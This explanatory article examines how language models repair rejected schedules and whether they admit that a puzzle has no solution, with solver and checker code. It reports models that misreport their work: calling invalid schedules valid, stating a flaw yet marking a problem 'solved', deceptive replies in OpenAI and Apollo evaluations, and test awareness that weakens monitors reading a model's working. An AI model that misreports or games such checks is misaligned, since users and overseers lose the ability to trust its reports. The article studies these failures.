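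In another condition, the checker falsely claimed that a correctly coloured pair was wrong. GPT-4 changed 94% of those pairs too. Either it did not compare the complaint with the puzzle first, or the comparison had no effect.

Precise feedback could have helped modestly even though the totals were equal, because with 100 puzzles each rate has a margin of error of about ten points. But the experiment shows why a successful third attempt is weak evidence that a chatbot understood what was wrong with the first two.

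### Later models and more helpful feedback

Sharma and Sharma's scheduling benchmark grades only one reply, so it can't show how current models repair a rejected schedule. Most of the newer evidence on rejected answers comes from mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

Precise feedback helped more in *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, had up to ten rounds to correct each wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer when it wrote the feedback, but a filter kept that answer out of the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with this feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

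This doesn't quite reverse the GPT-4 result, because the feedback differed. A colouring checker identifies which pairs clash, while a tutor who knows the solution can explain which step went wrong and how to continue. Few users who reject a rota could explain that.

Even with such help, every model levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why the two Claude versions failed on the questions they never got right. Depending on the Claude version and the test, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications.

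The problem is plainest in the multiple-choice questions. A person who is told "wrong" after each incorrect choice on a four-option question will reach the right one by the fourth attempt. The models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a model repeats its wrong answers. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct answer in a single attempt. They then gave it five attempts at each problem, with only a request to try again between attempts. For about 70% of the problems it failed to solve, the model gave the same answer all five times.

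Reinforcement learning also reduced the variety of answers in other models. The share of new answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. Exact repeats may be rarer with schedules, because a schedule contains far more detail than a number. Counting identical tables would also miss copies that differ only in their labels.

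Without outside feedback, repeated correction is even less reliable. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy usually levelled off after one or two rounds, and that later revisions of free-form answers increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models relying on their own checks broke more answers than they fixed.

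Results are better in programming. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave models error messages and failed tests after each attempt at the 32 problems they had failed most often. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over the rounds, although part of the gain may come from having more attempts. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models that wrote logic programs for a solver succeeded 54.6% of the time without revisions and 78.0% with them.

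These results don't transfer directly to a rota in a chat, because moving one shift changes what is possible for many others, whereas a programmer can often correct one faulty line without changing the rest of the program. Even in code, checker feedback doesn't always lead to real repairs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model that had to write provably correct programs often responded to errors the checker reported with trivial edits.

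### Copying the rejected answer

A chatbot may repeat a rejected schedule because the schedule stays in the conversation. A language model generates its reply from the whole conversation, and text that has already appeared there is more likely to appear again.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to write commands for simulated office software, such as one to look up a contact. Gumaan compared the probability of a wrong command before the attempt with its probability once the conversation included that command and its error message. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

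To find out whether the models had misunderstood the error message, he replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and across his tests the command's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't make them less likely to do so. Replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

The right command also became more likely, because it shared most of its text with the wrong one, but its probability rose less. The same problem is more acute with a schedule. The correct repair of the nine-person schedule changes only two digits of the rejected table, so the model should copy almost everything, and its tendency to repeat the old text is harmful only at those two digits.

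It is unclear how much of this applies to the models behind current chatbots, which are far larger. The effect was weaker in larger models from the same family, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating the trend.

A study of newer models found that a model's earlier replies make its final answer slightly worse on average. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, in conversations where the user revealed the requirements of a task a little at a time. They then replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged." The final answers improved by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies, so the improvement did not come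 from shortening the conversation.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had ended with a worse result than a single complete request produced, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements did not change the outcome, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved it. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of these improvements may be luck.

These conversations contained incomplete requests, and the user didn't reject any answers. The same is true of the conversations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which found that performance dropped by an average of 39% when users revealed instructions gradually. That study attributes part of the drop to models relying too much on their own premature answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the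 model misunderstands what the user wants. Either problem could affect someone who adds the rules of a rota one complaint at a time.

A model can also repeat a wrong answer without copying it, by arriving at it again from the puzzle itself. If it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 on each attempt, whatever the user says in between, five attempts will all give that answer 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain their 70% this way, since training had concentrated the model's probability on a few answers.

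### Agreeing without repairing

Another explanation is that training may reward chatbots more for admitting an error than for fixing it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. Raters can see at once whether a reply accepts a correction politely, but they have to check the whole table to know whether the new schedule is valid.

The evidence for that account is weak. GPT-4's acceptance of false complaints shows that it would act on a correction without checking it, but not that ratings had taught it to. The prompts also told GPT-4 that its colouring was wrong and asked only for colours, so it could not object without ignoring the requested format. The models in *Feedback Friction* did the opposite, keeping wrong answers after accurate criticism. ChatGPT did both in one reply in May 2025, when it agreed with the user's objection but returned the same darts schedule.

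There is better evidence that ordinary training gives models little practice at correcting a rejected answer. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained their model on conversations with several attempts and the message "try again", its success rate over several rounds was up to 14 percentage points higher than with training on single attempts.

Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *FC-SWE* with a small coding model, Qwen3.5-4B. After a failed attempt, they restored the original code and showed the model its rejected patch and the test results. The untrained model repaired 11.6% of its failures this way, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 15.7%. In both cases, independent new attempts did better than attempts with feedback. A version trained to recover from failures repaired 19.0% and did better with feedback than with a new attempt.

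So a rejected answer and an error report can help a model that has learned to use them. These experiments cannot show whether the companies behind the main chatbots train them this way for scheduling.

A local fix can fail even when the model neither copies nor agrees too eagerly. GPT-4 changed nearly all the pairs that the checker named. In the nine-person schedule, eleven of the twelve swaps that resolve the user's complaint still leave the schedule invalid. Even a model without these habits would have to search again, and might have to undo choices the user never mentioned.

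### Whether to start a fresh conversation

Common advice is to start a new conversation when a chatbot gets stuck. If having the rejected table in the conversation makes the chatbot more likely to copy it, starting over should help.

Yang (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *Why Retrying Fails* that clearing the conversation before a retry always helps. But he assumes in his mathematical model that failed attempts raise the error rate of later ones, so his conclusion follows from the assumption. His real-world evidence is a coding system that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 98.6% within three.

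That gap could arise because some tasks are hard, even if the conversation does no harm. Yang himself cites a system that made five fresh attempts and solved 49.5% of tasks, although the same calculation predicts 86.7%. His model matches the first system's results almost exactly, but he chose one of the model's two error rates to produce that match.

Experiments give the advice modest support at best. In *FC-SWE*, new attempts did better than attempts with feedback unless the model had been trained for recovery. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested 30 scenarios with deliberately cluttered conversations and found that branching to a cleaner one improved reply quality by 2.5%. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), coding agents that continued with a fresh context failed in different ways but did not succeed more often.

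Starting afresh can make a model more likely to repeat a mistake. Gumaan let one small model work freely on 24 office tasks, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token. When the failed commands stayed in the conversation, 31% of its failures exactly repeated an earlier one. When he deleted them, 80% did, because the model received the same text as before and made the same choices. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, which makes an exact repeat less likely, but a wrong answer that the model rates as highly probable can still recur.

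Starting a new conversation is therefore mainly another random try, and it helps only if someone checks the result. It makes most sense when the rejected schedule has many faults. If a single swap would make the schedule valid, it may be worth keeping, since a fresh attempt discards the parts that were right.

The new request should also differ from the old one. A user can put all the constraints in a single message and describe the earlier failure without pasting the rejected table, for example by writing that some pairs in a previous schedule met twice, on different days. Gumaan's results support this, though only for very small models. Jiang and colleagues improved results further by generating 25 answers per round and discarding any that the model had already given. A user can do something similar by rejecting repeats and relabelled copies before checking anything else.

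## Whether models admit that they have no solution

If a puzzle has no valid schedule, more attempts won't help, and the model should reply that none exists. A model that has searched without finding a valid schedule, but can't rule one out, should say that instead. Either reply is more useful to the user than an invalid schedule presented as meeting every rule.

### A fifth day for nine people

The nine-person puzzle has no solution if the organiser asks for a fifth day. After four valid days, everyone has already met all eight others. Five days contain 45 meetings, but there are only 36 pairs, so every five-day schedule has at least nine repeated meetings.

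This makes the five-day request a clear test of whether a chatbot reports its result accurately, because any claim of success is false, whatever the table contains. Checking the same claim for four days requires counting the pairs in the table. The four-day request is still useful as a control, because without it a model that called every puzzle impossible would get a perfect score.

| Reply | Four days requested | Five days requested |
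|---|---|---|
| A schedule, with a claim that no pair meets twice | True if the schedule is valid | False |
| "No such schedule exists" | False | True |
| "I did not find one" | True if the model found none | True if the model found none |

Solvers distinguish between the last two replies. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026) describes a system for a water utility whose solver returns "infeasible" only if it has proved that no roster exists. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown". A chatbot that has tried a dozen arrangements without success can justify only "unknown", unless it also has an argument that no arrangement works, like the count of meetings.

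### Three ways to a false success report

Suppose a chatbot returns the four valid days from the first section, adds 125 346 789 as day 5, and writes that no pair meets twice, although nine pairs do. This could have happened in three ways.

| What happened | What the working might contain |
|---|---|
| The model did not check | The five days, with no comparison between them |
| The model checked wrongly | A comparison of day 5 with day 4 only, which finds no repeats |
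| The working shows the fault, but the reply leaves it out | "Only eight others to meet, so day 5 must repeat pairs" |

The first two are mistakes, since nothing in the working contradicts the reply. Only the third might be deception, because the model wrote one thing in its working and told the user the opposite. Even that could be innocent, since the model may have decided a few lines later that the objection was wrong, or lost track of it over thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1's invented Baudelaire quotation is a fairly clear example of the third case, since the working described the answer as made up and the reply did not.

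The model's working is the most direct evidence of why it reported a wrong schedule as correct, but a researcher can also paste the finished schedule into a new conversation and ask only whether any pair meets twice. If the model usually finds the repeats there, inability to find them doesn't explain the false report. This test can't show whether the model never checked the schedule or found the repeats and didn't report them.

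Changing the model's instructions can help separate honest miscounts from deliberate false reports. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 had a goal to pursue and could report a false value. It did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions strongly emphasized the goal. Stronger instructions would not make honest miscounts seven times as common. In the runs with stronger instructions, GPT-5 typically reasoned explicitly that the goal took priority before it reported a false value.

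If a model's working doesn't mention a fault, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model missed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the working was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about what to write in it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A model that can do this could also detect a repeated pair in its schedule without writing it down.

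### Planning problems with no solution

When OpenAI launched o1, it claimed the model could recognise unsolvable problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. They took 100 small problems and added one condition to each goal that made it impossible to reach. They stated the problems in a formal planning language so that o1-preview couldn't reasonably read "on" loosely. They also tried a version that replaced the familiar words with random strings.

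| Reply from o1-preview | Ordinary version | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problem: said it was unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable problem: empty plan, no explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable problem: full plan, necessarily wrong | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problem: said it was unsolvable | 0% | 11.5% |

o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 solvable problems, but it still gave a complete plan for more than half of the impossible ones. Earlier models did worse and almost never called any problem impossible.

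The last row shows the opposite error, calling a solvable problem impossible. In the ordinary version, o1-preview never did this, so the user could trust its rare verdicts of "impossible". With random strings, if half of all problems were unsolvable, that verdict would be right 58% of the time (16/27.5), only slightly better than chance.

Some of the wrong plans came with arguments that they were correct. In one reply, o1-preview accepted a plan because a required condition had been true at some point, although it no longer held at the end. In another, it counted one block as "on" a second when a third lay between them. In both cases, the model seems to have checked the plan against an easier rule than the real one. But OpenAI kept o1's full working private, so Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't see whether that working identified the problem as impossible before the model produced the argument.

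### Newer tests on impossible puzzles

o1-preview is now two years old, and later models do much better on puzzles. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, assembled 899 test problems, of which 441 have no solution. For the puzzles, a program proved that no solution existed. For the competition mathematics, a language model wrote contradictions into ordinary questions and people checked the results.

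The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of solvable problems the model solved, and the second is the share of unsolvable problems it recognised as unsolvable. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. In Hitori, the player removes numbers from a grid until none repeats in a row or column.

| Problems | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort | Gemini 3 |
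|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 98% / 78% | 14% / 50% | 94% / 94% |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 84% / 94% | 8% / 82% | 100% / 98% |
| Hitori | 70% / 86% | 6% / 12% | 98% / 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 85% / 40% | 62% / 43% | 95% / 21% |
| Average of all seven sets | 88% / 84% | 46% / 67% | 97% / 84% |

Gemini 3 was close to perfect on the puzzles, but it recognised only about a fifth of the impossible mathematics questions. One possible reason is that a thorough search of a small puzzle will always reach the contradiction, whereas a model may be able to answer a mathematics question without encountering it. In a scheduling puzzle, a model that places every shift will eventually find the conflict, but one that fills in a familiar pattern, such as a rotation, may miss it.

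The second figure in each cell can also mislead. GPT-5.1 solved only 8% of the solvable Hamiltonian cycle problems, so some of its 82% may come from calling nearly everything unsolvable. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, recognised 86% of the impossible easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones.

*TSLM* (2026), a language model trained to write out several branches of a search, ended without a solution on 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles. That is the correct result, but the same caution applies, because a search that overlooks solutions also ends without one.

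### Stating the flaw and answering anyway

The most recent evidence comes from engineering mechanics. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 30 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other was impossible because a single value or assumption had been changed. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

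One problem concerns a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower than before, which can't happen. GPT-6 Astra answered "cannot solve" and cited the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 5 used the gauge reading in its calculation and took it as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading without questioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading contradicted the rest of the problem, set it aside, solved the corrected problem, and marked it "solved".

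| Model | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 | Most common or notable failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 each | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | Stated the flaw but marked the problem "solved" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | Stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | Made a relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion (14 times) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | Mostly showed no check |
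| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | Refused because the calculation was hard by hand |

The last model also rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems, always giving the same reason, so its ten rejections of flawed problems aren't evidence that it found any flaws. The other thirteen models rejected few valid problems, and 275 of their 279 rejections of flawed ones gave the right reason. Models that solved more valid problems didn't necessarily reject more impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only seven.

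Haiku's usual failure resembles the first of the three cases, and Sonnet 5's resembles the second. Fable 5.1's answer doesn't quite fit the third, because it told the user about the flaw. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected version. In five of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose. An engineer who read the whole reply would find the warning, but a program that read only the status would miss it. The scheduling equivalent is a five-day table with a tick beside "no repeats" and a note underneath that a few repeats were unavoidable.

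These counts are not very stable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth run about a day after the first tests. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its answers vary that much. Eight of the 12 replies that stated the flaw concern the beam and the gauge, where it is natural to ignore one bad reading. Other language models, not engineers, sorted the failures into types.

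The wording of the status greatly affected how often the models rejected impossible problems. In another run, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from nine. But Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems, down from 24, and wrongly called two valid problems flawed. "Cannot solve" may sound like an admission of the model's own failure, so a model that can solve a corrected version of the problem may not choose it. The request to name a defect may also have prompted the models to look for one.

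A user who needs a rota could ask a chatbot for either a valid schedule or the rules that make one impossible. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works for scheduling. The benchmarks can't show it; Jain and Wetter, for example, removed every puzzle for which their solver found no valid schedule.

### Questions with missing information

Fable 5.1 stated its doubts in its reply, whereas models in an earlier study mostly kept them in their working. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary fact from each of 582 school mathematics questions, so that no single answer followed. They counted an abstention if the model pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact. They also used GPT-4o to check each step of four reasoning models' working for doubt about whether the question could be answered.

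| Model | Doubted the question in its working | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| S1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% |
| A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 83.3% | 24.6% |

The fourth model, QwQ-32B, expressed doubt about 99.6% of these questions. In a simpler set of 50 formulas with undefined letters, such as ln(a + b), it expressed doubt every time and never abstained. The models expressed doubt early, at about the second step on average for DeepSeek-R1, but continued writing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 3,200 tokens per incomplete question, compared with 1,200 per original question. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

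This evidence for the third case is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a model can write "maybe the question is missing something" and then wrongly decide that it isn't, so its doubt doesn't show that it knew about the gap. Second, Fan and colleagues' definition of abstaining leaves out replies that state an assumption openly and then answer, as Fable 5.1 did. Some of the difference of 79 percentage points between how often DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt and how often it abstained may therefore come from replies that did tell the user about the gap.

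Missing information also differs from an impossible demand. If a user forgets to mention one of the rules for a rota, the puzzle gets easier, and the model can return a schedule that meets every rule it was given. A forgotten quantity, such as the length of a task, is more like an impossible demand. A model that assumes the task takes two hours, without saying so, can produce a neat schedule and report that it works.

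### Why training may favour a guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual way of grading language models encourages them to guess. Suppose training gives one point for a valid schedule and nothing for any other reply, including "I could not solve it". A model with any chance of success then scores higher on average by writing a schedule than by admitting failure. With a 5% chance, for example, it averages 0.05 points instead of zero.

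Suppose instead that an invalid schedule costs c points and an admission still earns zero. With a chance p of success, a guess then pays only if

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 1, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If c is 3, the threshold is 75%.

On an impossible puzzle, the original scheme gives every answer zero, so it neither rewards nor discourages inventing a schedule. A model that invents one would have to be carrying over a habit of guessing from solvable puzzles.

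As a second explanation, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn to be overconfident or to "trick" graders that can't check the answer, even when the models' working shows uncertainty, because a successful attempt earns a high reward. Such graders will tend to score confident summaries higher, just as raters may prefer polite corrections. This should matter less when a program marks the schedule, since the program ignores the summary, though it would still reward guessing.

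Both accounts are plausible, but the experiments fit other explanations too. In Fan and colleagues' tests, o1 abstained on 55.7% of the incomplete questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 16.5%, although both learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Older models without such training abstained on 44% to 55%. Fan and colleagues suspect that training did too little to limit the length of the working. In their tests, a small model also wrote longer working and abstained less after training on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies, so a model can pick up the habit by imitation, without being rewarded for guessing.

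Models may also lack practice. *TSLM* attributes the problem to ordinary models never having seen training examples without a solution. Yang and Wang mention another possible explanation, that models go along with requests they recognise as illogical unless the prompt permits them to refuse. Their results fit both this explanation and the one about grading, and they did not design the experiment to decide between them. Adding a status field alone changed the models' answers, so training can't have fixed the habit very firmly.

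The program around the model can also push it towards an answer. *ORPilot* (2026) is a tool in which a language model translates a business problem for a solver. If the solver reports that no valid plan exists, the tool treats this as an error and prompts the model to revise its translation. This helps if the translation was wrong, but if the requirements really conflict, the model can get a plan from the solver only by changing the problem.

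### Training models to report failure

If training can discourage admissions, it should also be able to encourage them. Peng and colleagues tried this with small Qwen models, using 637 problems, 289 of them unsolvable. A model earned one point for a correct answer or a correct "unsolvable", and nothing for a wrong answer to a solvable problem. It lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The model could also reply that a problem was beyond its capacity. This earned

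λ × (τ − β)

where β is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were right, τ is a threshold and λ sets the size of the reward. An admission therefore paid off on problems the model usually failed and cost it points on those it usually solved.

After this training, Qwen3-4B recognised 87.5% of the unsolvable test problems, up from 38.8%. It also solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. When the training set contained no unsolvable problems, the models didn't learn to recognise them, and a penalty for false refusals made them stop refusing altogether.

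The rewards leave a loophole for weaker models. Suppose that a model can't solve any of the problems and can't tell which are unsolvable. If it calls all of them unsolvable, it is right about 45% of the time and earns

0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18 points

on average, which is better than the zero it would get for wrong answers. This may be part of what happened with Qwen3-1.7B. After training, it recognised 95% of the impossible easy mazes but still couldn't solve any of the others. A larger penalty would close the loophole but might also discourage correct refusals.

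OpenAI used a similar idea for GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed a network connection that wasn't there, some search tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to an image that the user hadn't attached. When OpenAI tested the finished model in similar situations, the model made fewer false claims than o3, the company's previous reasoning model. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

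### Developers' own figures

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The table gives OpenAI's main published figures, none of which is a rate for scheduling puzzles.

| What OpenAI counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in typical conversations that a monitor flagged for any kind of deception | o3: 4.8% | GPT-5: 2.1% |
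| Deceptive replies to coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove | o3: 47% | GPT-5: 17% |
| Deceptive replies when the browsing tools were broken | o3: 61% | GPT-5: 11% |
| Deceptive replies about a missing image | o3: 87% | GPT-5: 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model held back (higher is better) | o3: 44% | GPT-5: 53% |
| Simulated coding tasks with a low-severity flag for any kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.6% |

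"GPT-5" in the table is the reasoning version. The first row's figures come from a monitor, another program that read the models' working. In a test on OpenAI's internal data, 81% of the replies it flagged were actually deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If both figures held for typical conversations, the errors would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But the 81% depends on how common deception is in the data, so it may not hold for typical conversations.

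The first row covers much more than false claims of finished work. In one category, for instance, the model didn't cite sources although its instructions required it to. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 added unnecessary requests for confirmation and the use of a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The row also leaves out many false success reports. If a model checks a rota badly and sincerely reports that it is valid, its reply matches its reasoning, so the monitor has nothing to flag. But if a model claims "I checked every pair" without doing so, that would count as deception even if the schedule happened to be valid.

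Most conversations contain no impossible task and no puzzle that the model has just failed to solve, so GPT-5 could misreport its work in 2.1% of all replies and still call most of its invalid rotas valid. The other rows are closer to the case of a failed schedule, since the models faced tasks they couldn't complete, but those tasks involved code, web searches and images.

In a coding test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI counted how often each model falsely reported that it had completed an action, had access to a tool, had verified something or was still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra. In a second test, where a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how common the fault is in either model. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misleading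 replies, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such replies in its products.

The last row of the table mixes overstated success with other misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions. It comes from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI had the two newer models continue each task with simulated tools, and a monitor judged the results mainly from the models' working. This method is less reliable for Astra, which OpenAI says is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its working.

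Signs of test awareness also appeared more often in Astra's working, in 9.6% of these tasks against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests by Apollo Research at Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because of this, and because it had only three days, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence either way. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

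## Handing the puzzle to a solver or an outside checker

A chatbot can translate a scheduling puzzle into constraints and let a solver search for the answer, or it can propose schedules and let an outside checker reject the bad ones. Either way, a program takes over a step that language models often get wrong. But the user's sentences must still be turned into exact rules, usually by the model.

### Translating the puzzle

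The user describes the puzzle in ordinary language, and the model turns it into a program that states the variables and constraints. A solver then searches for a schedule that satisfies the constraints.

In the nine-person puzzle, the variables are group numbers, one for each person on each day. This program uses Z3, a free solver that works with the Python programming language:

```python
from itertools import combinations
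from z3 import Int, Solver, If, Sum

people, days = range(1, 10), range(1, 5)
group = {(p, d): Int(f"group_{p}_{d}") for p in people for d in days}
s = Solver()

# every group number is 1, 2 or 3
for p in people:
    for d in days:
        s.add(group[p, d] >= 1, group[p, d] <= 3)

# three people in each group
for d in days:
    for k in (1, 2, 3):
        s.add(Sum([If(group[p, d] == k, 1, 0) for p in people]) == 3)

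# each pair shares a group on exactly one day
for p, q in combinations(people, 2):
    s.add(Sum([If(group[p, d] == group[q, d], 1, 0) for d in days]) == 1)

print(s.check())
```

The expression `If(condition, 1, 0)` is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each sum is a count. For each pair of people, the last rule counts the days on which they have the same group number and requires the total to be 1. The program needs only one line for the 12 rules about group size and one for the 36 rules about pairs.

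The 36 group numbers have 3³⁶ possible combinations, about 150 million billion. Roughly 26 million of these are correct, and the solver has to find only one. There are that many because each of the 20,160 valid schedules can be written in 1,296 ways by renumbering its groups.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* why having a language model translate a puzzle for a solver is appealing. With n variables that each have d allowed values, the work of writing down the puzzle grows roughly with n + d, while the search can grow with dⁿ. Many researchers therefore expected translation to lose less accuracy than direct solving as puzzles get larger.

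The last line of the program prints "sat" if the solver found a schedule, "unsat" if it proved that none exists, and "unknown" if it stopped without an answer. The user can ask for a fifth day by changing `range(1, 5)` to `range(1, 6)`. The program will then print "unsat" if the solver finishes.

### A proof about the wrong puzzle

The solver's result is certain only for the constraints in the program. Suppose the model writes the pair rule only for neighbours in the list (1-2, 2-3 and so on up to 8-9). The program still runs and looks much the same, but the solver could now return the earlier faulty schedule, with 8 and 9 swapped on day 4. All eight neighbouring pairs meet exactly once in that schedule, and the eight faulty pairs are among the 28 that the rule no longer covers.

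If a rule is too strict, the solver may prove that the program has no solution when the puzzle has thousands. Some changes to the rules are harmless. If the program requires each pair to meet at most once instead of exactly once, the four-day answers stay the same, because there are 36 pairs and four days contain exactly 36 pair meetings.

An "unsat" result can be useful even to someone who has never used a solver. Schwartz, in *New Life Hack*, describes assigning eight people to escape rooms when some arrived late or left early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 both failed to find a workable plan. ChatGPT then wrote a program for OR-Tools, Google's package of solvers. The first version had no solution, but after Schwartz added some time slots and moved others, the solver found one. If the first program stated his rules correctly, the original puzzle was impossible, so neither chatbot could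 have solved it.

### A checker around the model

In the other arrangement, the model searches for a schedule and outside programs check it. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a schedule, and one program checks that the reply has the right format. If it does, other programs test it against the constraints. When they find faults, a controller combines their messages with the original puzzle and the rejected answer into a new prompt. The loop ends when a schedule passes every test or the model reaches the limit on rounds, which was ten in the main experiment.

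For the nine-person puzzle, the checker has to count pairs:

```python
from collections import Counter
from itertools import combinations

def check(days):
    problems = []
    if len(days) != 4:
        problems.append("there should be four days")
    for n, day in enumerate(days, 1):
        groups = day.split()
        if [len(g) for g in groups] != [3, 3, 3]:
            problems.append(f"day {n}: wrong group sizes")
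        if sorted("".join(groups)) != list("123456789"):
            problems.append(f"day {n}: someone is missing or repeated")
    met = Counter(pair for day in days for g in day.split()
                  for pair in combinations(sorted(g), 2))
    for pair in combinations("123456789", 2):
        if met[pair] != 1:
            problems.append(f"{pair[0]}-{pair[1]}: {met[pair]} meetings")
    return problems
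```

Given the faulty schedule as `["123 456 789", "147 258 369", "159 267 348", "169 248 357"]`, the checker returns eight lines, one for each faulty pair. It returns an empty list for the correct schedule. It doesn't use the solver or the solver program's rules, so it works equally well on a schedule that a chatbot or a person wrote.

Gundawar and colleagues ran the loop on four sets of planning and scheduling tasks. The models are from 2024, so their scores are outdated, but the effect of adding a checker is still informative.

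| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, with checker | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
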